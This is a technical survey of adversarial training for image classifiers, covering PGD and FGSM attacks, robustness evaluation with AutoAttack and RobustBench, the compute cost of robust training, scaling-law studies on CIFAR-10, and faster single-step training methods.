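# The Cost of Adversarial Training and the Transfer of Adversarial Robustness

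## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its input to fool it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly can still fail on a copy that looks the same to a person if an attacker has shifted the pixel values by small, carefully chosen amounts. Adversarial training feeds the model such altered copies throughout training. It withstands attacks better than nearly any other defense researchers have tried, but it takes a lot of computation because the altered copies have to be recomputed as the model changes. Researchers therefore also study whether robustness carries over from one model, dataset or task to another.

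*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. It starts with an image x that the classifier correctly puts in class c, a distance measure d, and a limit ε (epsilon). An altered image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gives z any label other than c, d(x, z) is at most ε, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The last two conditions make up the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. A claim of robustness means very little without a stated threat model.

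The most common threat model lets the attacker change every colour value in an image at once, each by at most ε = 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so the limit is about 0.031, or 3% of the full range. A value stored as 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Researchers call this the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") threat model because it limits the largest single change. The ℓ2 version instead limits the overall Euclidean length of the change. With either version, researchers usually also make the white-box assumption that the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights.

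Researchers choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same, and it usually does. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck, and showed the resulting images to people. From this small study, they estimated that about one in ten attacked images no longer fitted its original label, so a score of 100% may not be desirable.

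### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over an average of maxima:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \underset{(x,y)\sim D}{\mathbb{E}} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In this formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output fits the correct label y less well. The model's weights are θ, and δ is a change to the image x, drawn from the set S of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause while the weights are fixed, and the search for that change is called the inner attack. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution D. The outer minimum is the training itself, which adjusts the weights to make that average as low as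 possible.

If the true worst-case loss were small for an image, no allowed change could fool the model on it. The trouble is that nobody can compute the true maximum for a deep network, since the loss has a great many separate peaks within the limit. Mądry and colleagues argued that this matters less than one would expect. They restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the peaks it reached, though far apart, had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. (An isolated higher peak could still exist. Their search just never hit one.)

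The outer step trained the network on the attacked images in the ordinary way. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

### FGSM and PGD

Two attacks do most of the work. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

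$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of this rate and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

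The projection Π moves any pixel outside the limit to the nearest allowed value, by clipping in the ℓ∞ case.

For example, a pixel might have an original value of 100/255 (0.392), with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit ε, which might put this pixel at 105/255 (0.412).

- Step one: the gradient at this pixel is +0.03, say. Only the plus sign counts, so the pixel rises by 2/255 to 107/255 (0.420). That is 7/255 from the original, within the limit, and the projection leaves it alone.
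- Step two: the attack recomputes the gradient at the altered image and gets +0.004. The pixel rises to 109/255 (0.427), which is 9/255 from the original and therefore too far. The projection puts it back at 108/255 (0.424).

FGSM, with the same gradient sign at the original image, would have moved the pixel from 100/255 to 108/255 in one step, the same final value that PGD reached. But if the second gradient had been negative, PGD would have moved the pixel back to 105/255, whereas FGSM computes the gradient only once. A second clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so a pixel that starts at 250/255 stops at 255/255 even though the perturbation limit would allow 258/255.

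The number in names like PGD-7 and PGD-20 is the number of steps. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, and these passes account for most of the extra computation in adversarial training. FGSM needs much less computation, but training on it can make robustness against multi-step attacks collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

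Many later models train on a different loss, TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image when the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images disagree. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, makes the outputs agree more but somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy ought to be the share on which no allowed change fools it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the usual threat models. So in practice researchers run an attack and count the images that survive. An image that survives may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed.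 The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look better than it is. (Certification methods prove a lower bound instead, often a very pessimistic one.)

One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and the same ε, its accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later ran a stronger set of attacks on a model from the same group with nearly the same clean accuracy (87.14%) and measured 44.04% accuracy. The figures level off, so for this kind of model, a decent PGD attack already finds most of the adversarial examples that a stronger attack would.

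*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves an attack without useful gradients to follow but does not remove the adversarial examples. Some of these defences put a step with no derivative into the network, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around these obstacles and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which was among the nine, kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

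Gradient masking can also occur without a deliberate trick. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the classifier's predictions. Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective on a published CIFAR-10 model until they divided the logits by a constant, after which the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The model's accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

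Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking, including one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, attacks without gradients that beat attacks with them, and random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. But a model can pass all these checks and still be masking its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns of this in defences that inject random noise.

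### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, has become the standard robustness test for images. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and checks their effect on the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are fixed, which prevents the inventor of a defence from weakening the test through poor tuning, whether accidental or deliberate.

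AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models without a random component. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The largest gap between attacks was on a CIFAR-10 model that scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves. They exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because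 no standard test measures the robustness of such models reliably.

Like any other attack, AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, and ranks models by that figure rather than by the AutoAttack score.

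That column matters for the top two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench. In April 2026 the first was the model from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a common type of image network with extra channels in each layer; the two numbers give its depth and width. The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same model. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% robust accuracy under PGD-50, and the leaderboard lists 75.28% under AutoAttack, which looks like a clear improvement. Under an attack adapted to the new operation, robust accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without it. The apparent gain may therefore have been only a failure of the attack, and differences of a point or two between methods deserve suspicion unless somebody has tried an adapted attack.

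In the same month, the top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench had 75.22% clean accuracy and only 42.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones and found that robust models still have lower clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Two meanings of "transferability"

The literature uses "transfer" in two senses. One is attack transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Mądry and colleagues use the word this way. When they ran PGD-7 on an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 model and tested the original on the resulting examples, its accuracy was 64.2%, against 50.0% when they attacked it directly. Examples made on a copy without adversarial training barely reduced its accuracy (86.0%, against 87.3% on clean images). Croce and colleagues, who compared many models, report that examples made on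 ordinary models transfer strongly to robust ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 86.0% figure. They found that examples made on robust models transfer poorly to ordinary ones.

The other meaning is robustness transfer, where a model's robustness on some task or dataset comes from another model or from other data. The model or data that supplies the robustness is the source, and the one meant to receive it is the target. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, use the term in this sense for two methods, fine-tuning (further training of a robust model on new data) and distillation (training a student model to imitate a robust teacher). Defenders want robustness to transfer but don't want attacks to, so "high transferability" in a paper can be a good or bad result for them, depending on which meaning is used.

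Robustness transfer can also mean using a robust model, unchanged, on data it was not trained on. Croce and colleagues tested a mild form of this by evaluating CIFAR-10 models on variants of that dataset, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, allows a much more demanding test. It was trained on pairs of images and captions, and it labels an image by comparing it with short written descriptions of the candidate classes, so it can be applied to a new dataset by writing out the class names.

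## What adversarial training costs, from operation counts and scaling studies

Each step of adversarial training takes several times as much arithmetic as a step of ordinary training, and a robust model needs many more images to learn from. Zhao and colleagues list time efficiency among the four main challenges for adversarial training in practice. The extra arithmetic is easy to count, but nobody knows exactly how many more images a robust model needs. The available estimates come from theorems about very simple data and from experiments with hundreds of trained models.

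### The count for one training step

Compute can be measured in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network to produce the class scores. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass because it does two calculations at every layer. It calculates how to change the layer's weights and how the loss depends on the layer's input, which is then used in the calculations for the layer before it. An ordinary training step includes one forward and one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

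A PGD step changes the image but not the weights, so it can skip the weight gradients. The backward pass then takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and the whole step takes about as much as two. Ten PGD steps take the compute of 20 forward passes, and the ordinary update on the finished adversarial example takes another 3. The total is 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training.

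Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at nine times, also with ten PGD steps. They trained with TRADES, whose comparison of clean and attacked outputs adds some passes:

- 1 forward pass on the clean image, to get the output that the attack tries to move away from
- 20 for the ten attack steps
- 2 forward passes to compute the loss, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image
- 4 for the backward pass, which now has to go through both images

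The total is 27, which matches the figure from an operation counter in their software. Reusing the first clean output could save one pass.

Other authors often write that adversarial training takes "T + 1 times" as much compute as ordinary training, where T is the number of attack steps. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts a full forward pass and a full backward pass for every attack step, which leads to this rule. Each attack step then takes 3 units, the same as an ordinary training step, so ten attack steps and one update take as much compute as 11 ordinary steps. The rule is correct for software that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them, but it is an overestimate for software that skips them. "N times", where N is the number of attack steps, is the same count without the final update.

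| Attack steps (T) | Plain adversarial training, (2T + 3)/3 | TRADES, (2T + 7)/3 | T + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11 |

Compute multiples from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different conventions. With ten attack steps, TRADES takes 17% more compute than plain adversarial training by operation count (27 against 23), but Debenedetti and colleagues put the difference at 8%.

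The multiple applies to one pass over one image, and robust models usually need many passes. Debenedetti and colleagues tried an older recipe with 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and a newer one with 400, which quadruples the total arithmetic. Training a large WideResNet for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES took them more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, even with the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

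### Why a robust model needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The network had enough capacity to fit the training data robustly, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

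They then proved that a gap of this kind can be unavoidable. In their model, every data point is a list of d numbers. A coin toss picks the class, +1 or −1. The data point is the class multiplied by a fixed vector θ\*, plus independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate. The vector has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most a small constant times d^(1/4). Under these assumptions, a single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% ordinary error, with high probability. To get the robust error down to 1% when an attacker may shift every coordinate by ε, averaging the examples works once their number n satisfies

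$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for some constant c. (This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is still enough.) No other method can do much better. If θ\* is random and n is smaller than this by a factor of about log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always answering with the same class.

A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. Suppose d = 10,000 and, ignoring constants, each coordinate has a signal of about 1 and noise of about 10. A classifier built from one example uses that example as its weights, so the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on clean data, because 10,000 random errors largely cancel out. But an attacker can make the errors add up by shifting each coordinate by up to ε in whichever direction pushes the score toward the wrong class. The total shift in the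 score is about ε × 10 × 10,000, or 100,000ε, against a typical margin of 10,000, so the attack succeeds once ε passes about 0.1. Averaging √d = 100 examples cuts the noise in the weights from 10 to 1, and the attacker then needs an ε several times as large.

For CIFAR-10, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and √d is about 55. Robust training on CIFAR-10 does not necessarily need 55 times as many images, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and the photographs do not follow two Gaussian distributions. Schmidt and colleagues give a second example, in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and the gap disappears. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes the attack and needs no more data than an ordinary classifier. So two datasets can be equally easy for ordinary learning but differ greatly in difficulty for robust learning.

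Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case, in which robust learning needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with d. The first d − 1 coordinates are random, each +1 or −1. The label is a function of these coordinates, drawn at random from all possible functions. The last coordinate has the same sign as the label but a tiny size δ. An ordinary classifier can always predict the label correctly from the sign of the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the others. Because the function is random, learning it requires seeing its value for every combination of those coordinates.

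Even a million training examples are nearly useless in this construction. It sets d at 27 for that many examples, which leaves 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations of the first 26 coordinates. The examples cover at most 1.5% of them. On the rest, any algorithm can only guess, and its average robust accuracy stays below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists in every case, but it can't be found from the data.

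The size of these gaps depends heavily on what the attacker may do. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studied inputs of n bits and very simple rules that output 1 when every bit in some chosen set is 1. With uniformly random inputs, a learner can find a robust version of the rule from a number of examples polynomial in n if the attacker may flip up to about log n bits. If the number of bits the attacker may flip grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

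These results refute the argument that if a task has a robust solution and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, the same data should also yield a robust classifier. I would not apply any of them to natural images. Prach and Lampert's bound is an average over all possible labelling functions, nearly all of which are pure noise, whereas the labels of photographs follow patterns that a network can learn.

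Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the problem in CIFAR-10. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that are very useful to an ordinary classifier and that a small perturbation can wipe out. In another version of the dataset, they kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but removed those in between. Ordinary test accuracy was 86%, and robust test accuracy was 35%.

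They also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, holding total computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of robust accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less. However, these networks did not use adversarial training. Their architecture limits how much the output can change when the input changes, which gives a provable guarantee, and the threat model was ℓ2 with a limit of 36/255. The experiment supports the importance of data for robustness in general, but the 5-point figure doesn't apply to PGD training.

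### Scaling up on CIFAR-10

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. Much of the gain came from large models and from synthetic images, which made up for the shortage of real ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and by 2023 researchers were training on as many as 50 million synthetic ones. To find out how much larger models and more data could improve robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

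They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on datasets of between 5 million and 100 million images from seven versions of three image generators. The researchers measured each generator's quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and the generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Nearly every image appeared only once in a training run, so a larger dataset meant more new images. In total, they made 238 training runs with more than 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs).

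The cost of a run closely followed a simple rule:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \, N D$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of images the model sees, repeats included. The rule was never off by more than 1% across their runs. Their best model has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images:

$$7822 \times (3.66 \times 10^{8}) \times (5 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21}$$

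The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is 6ND FLOPs, where D counts tokens (pieces of text). The constant here is 7822 instead of 6. Adversarial training accounts for only a factor of nine of that increase, and the architecture accounts for the rest. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, and 27 passes take about 7,800. (Debenedetti and colleagues report that a WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters and takes 77.6 billion FLOPs per forward pass, which is also about 290 per parameter.) The constant would change with fewer attack steps, larger images or a different kind of network.

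The resulting model reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024 and still the top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026. Part of the improvement came from dividing computation better between model size and data. According to the scaling laws, the previous record model, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training budget, a model of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, and it takes less than a third of the computation to run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving a model from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation, which is worthwhile if the model will be used heavily.

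### The plateau near 90%

One of the fitted formulas for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

with A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow. E remains however large they get. These values are for a hypothetical generator with an FID of 0, and worse generators make E larger. A straight line fitted to the trained models converts the loss into accuracy:

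$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

At L = 0.48 this gives 89.8%, which matches the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. They estimate that reaching human level, which they also put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their record model, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs from 2024.

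A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images no longer have a right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study to test the second possibility. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images and then the clean originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked ones. On average, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

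The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four human labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. The others were too unclear to recognise. Assuming the labellers would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

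This is possible because the usual definition of robust accuracy holds the model to the original label, whatever the altered image looks like. Gourdeau and colleagues had already pointed out an odd consequence of this definition for inputs made of bits. If the correct answer is whether the number of 1s is odd, flipping any single bit changes it, so a classifier that is right about every input has a robust error of 100%. They prefer to compare the classifier's output with the correct answer for the altered input. This is hard to do for photographs, since somebody would have to label every altered image.

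The human study is weak evidence for the exact height of the plateau. Its three participants were all from the team that proposed the explanation. The images were also designed to fool one particular network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against images designed to fool them. Earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that people are easier to fool with images made by attacking a robust network, so the share of invalid images may grow as models improve. I still find the basic claim convincing, because it only requires that some attacked images look like another class, and the examples in the paper do.

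### How far the extrapolations can be trusted

The record model is a fair test of the formula because it is larger than any model used in the fit and was trained on five times as many images as the largest dataset used. With 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a loss of about 0.695 and a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The measured value was 73.71%, but so close a match is partly luck. The formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, the published constants are rounded, and the training data included repeated images and some real ones. Even so, an error of about a point would be good for a run that used almost six times the computation of the largest run in the fit.

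The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs extends the same curve by a factor of about four billion, and it is extremely sensitive to the target accuracy. With the published constants, 88% robust accuracy takes about 10²⁸ FLOPs and 89% takes about 10³¹, over a thousand times as much. The human figure of 90.46% is slightly above the formula's plateau of 89.8%, so the formula, taken literally, implies that no amount of computation would reach it. The estimate is best read as a sign that the target is far out of reach by this route.

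The estimated plateau also depends on the runs, formula and data quality assumed. Bartoldson and colleagues left small models trained on large datasets out of the fit. Including them raises E to 0.49 and lowers the plateau to 89.0%. A different formula they fitted gives an E of 0.52 and a plateau of 86.8%. All of these figures assume perfect synthetic data. For a generator about as good as their best ones, E is about 0.56 and the plateau is 84%. The linear relation between loss and accuracy comes from models that, by the formula, had at most about 71% robust accuracy, so nobody has checked whether it stays linear up to 90%. These uncertainties make the close match between the plateau and the human study look less impressive.

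Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion at about the same time with a simpler method. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied the model size, the loss, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, and the number of epochs. Some of the runs added one million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and fitted a power law:

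$$\text{accuracy} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

With an exponent this small, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so a model at 60% would reach 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a slightly larger gain near their record model, about 2.4 points for ten times the computation, if the extra goes into both a larger model and more images. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the computation.

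I would put much less weight on the power law than on the other formula. It has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts accuracies above 100%. Its exponent is given to only one significant digit, and an exponent of 0.015 instead of 0.01 would predict about 50% more improvement for every tenfold increase in computation. The fit is also fairly loose (R² = 0.76). Most importantly, the study used at most one million synthetic images, so the power law mainly describes what happens when computation grows but the data doesn't. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own results, accuracy rose faster with computation in the runs with synthetic images.

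They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One of their runs copied a published setup with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, but it reached 59.92%, even after they carefully checked their code. By their own power law, closing that gap through computation alone would take several hundred times as much computation. Either the published method depends on undocumented details, or there was a mistake somewhere. In both cases, a difference in the training recipe affected robust accuracy more than any increase in scale they could have run.

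In both studies, more computation alone brings slow progress on CIFAR-10. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarises them the same way and treats language models as a separate question. Neither study rules out a better method. A new architecture or training algorithm would have its own scaling constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues gained almost a point just by using a smaller model and more data.

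### ImageNet

Neither scaling study goes beyond CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues write that repeating theirs on ImageNet would take an impractical amount of computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave ImageNet to future work. Researchers who train robust ImageNet models use less computation for the attack. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a way to lose less clean accuracy in adversarial training, uses ten PGD steps on small datasets but only three on ImageNet. By the count above, this reduces the computation from 7.7 to 3 times that of ordinary training.

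The totals are still large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes several robust ImageNet models trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD. With 1.28 million training images, each model required 384 million image presentations at 9 forward passes each, or about 3.5 billion forward passes. Ordinary training for the same number of epochs would take about 1.2 billion, and training with a ten-step attack would take 8.8 billion. The record CIFAR-10 model needed 13.5 billion, though on far smaller images.

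The same paper suggests that some developers avoid adversarial training from scratch by starting from existing robust models. To find robust models independent of two networks it already used, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, the paper excluded seven of the 24 highest-ranked models on the ImageNet leaderboard in February 2025. Four were the two networks themselves and smaller versions of them. The other three started from the trained weights of one of the two, so their developers had not done adversarial training from scratch.

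## Experiments with cheaper attacks during training

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the computation in the inner attack. The fastest useful attack takes a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods now come within half a percentage point of PGD training in less than half the time. But a model trained with single-step attacks can lose all its robustness partway through a run while the training log still looks normal.

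### Using each gradient more than once

PGD training uses only the pixel gradient in an attack step and only the weight gradient in an update, although one backward pass can compute both. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, proposed a method that uses both, which they called free training:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the very start.
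2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to ±ε.
5. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m rounds, then go on to the next batch with δ as it stands.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of weight updates the same, so a run takes about as long as ordinary training. However, every attack step is one weight update out of date, and each new batch starts from a perturbation made for other images.

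Free training did surprisingly little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training of a WideResNet took 780 minutes, free training with m = 8 took 785, and PGD-7 training took 5,418. Under a 20-step attack with ten random restarts, robust accuracy was 46.33% for free training and 45.53% for PGD-7. Clean accuracy was about a point lower for free training. The number of repeats, m, matters a lot. Robust accuracy was only 33.41% with m = 2, and raising m from 8 to 10 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

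YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), also from 2019, reduces the computation within the attack. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so YOPO runs a full forward and backward pass, holds fixed the gradient that reaches the first layer from the layers above, and then updates the perturbation several times by recomputing only the first layer. In YOPO-5-3, five full passes give 15 updates of the perturbation. The fixed gradient becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves, which limits how many updates are worth making between full passes. Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's network and batch size and got 48.03% robust accuracy with free training, nearly the same as YOPO's published 47.98%.

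Other methods keep the perturbations themselves. FGSM-PGI starts each single-step attack from gradient information saved during earlier iterations, and FGSM-MEP starts from a running average of perturbations from earlier epochs. This saves attack steps but uses more memory. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase and measured their time and memory use. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, FGSM-PGI's GPU memory use peaked at 18.57 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for plain FGSM training.

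### FGSM from a random start

Free training takes full-size FGSM steps and still produces robust models, whereas earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point made the difference, because free training almost never starts its attack from the unaltered image. They kept the single step and changed only the start:

1. For every pixel, draw a random change between −ε and ε.
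2. Run a forward and a backward pass on the altered image to get the pixel gradient.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the total change to ±ε.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

The experiments used a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 10/255. A pixel that starts 5/255 below its original value and has a positive gradient ends 5/255 above it, so the attack can stop short of the limit.

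Small changes to this procedure greatly changed the results on CIFAR-10. The "fast recipe" in the table is a set of general speed-ups, unrelated to the attack, that Wong and colleagues applied to all the methods.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original recipe | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free (m = 8), original recipe | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
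| Free (m = 8), fast recipe | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| FGSM from zero, fast recipe | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |

The models trained with the fast recipe were tested against PGD-50 with ten random restarts. The two figures for the original recipe come from larger networks tested against weaker attacks, so the comparison slightly favors those models.

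### Where the time went

Training time fell 408-fold, from 4,966 minutes to 12.2, but the faster attack accounts for only a small part of the reduction. With the attack unchanged, PGD-7 training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 68.8, a factor of 72. A smaller network (ResNet-18) and 16-bit arithmetic, which modern GPUs handle much faster, cut the time per epoch from 1,456 seconds to 105, or about 14-fold. The rest of the 72-fold reduction came from a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let the network learn in about 40 epochs instead of 205.

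Replacing PGD-7 with random-start FGSM then cut total training time by a further factor of 5.7. Time per epoch fell by a factor of 4.1, from 105 seconds to 25, close to the factor of 4 expected from the T + 1 rule (8 ordinary steps against 2). The timings imply that the FGSM run also used fewer epochs, about 30.

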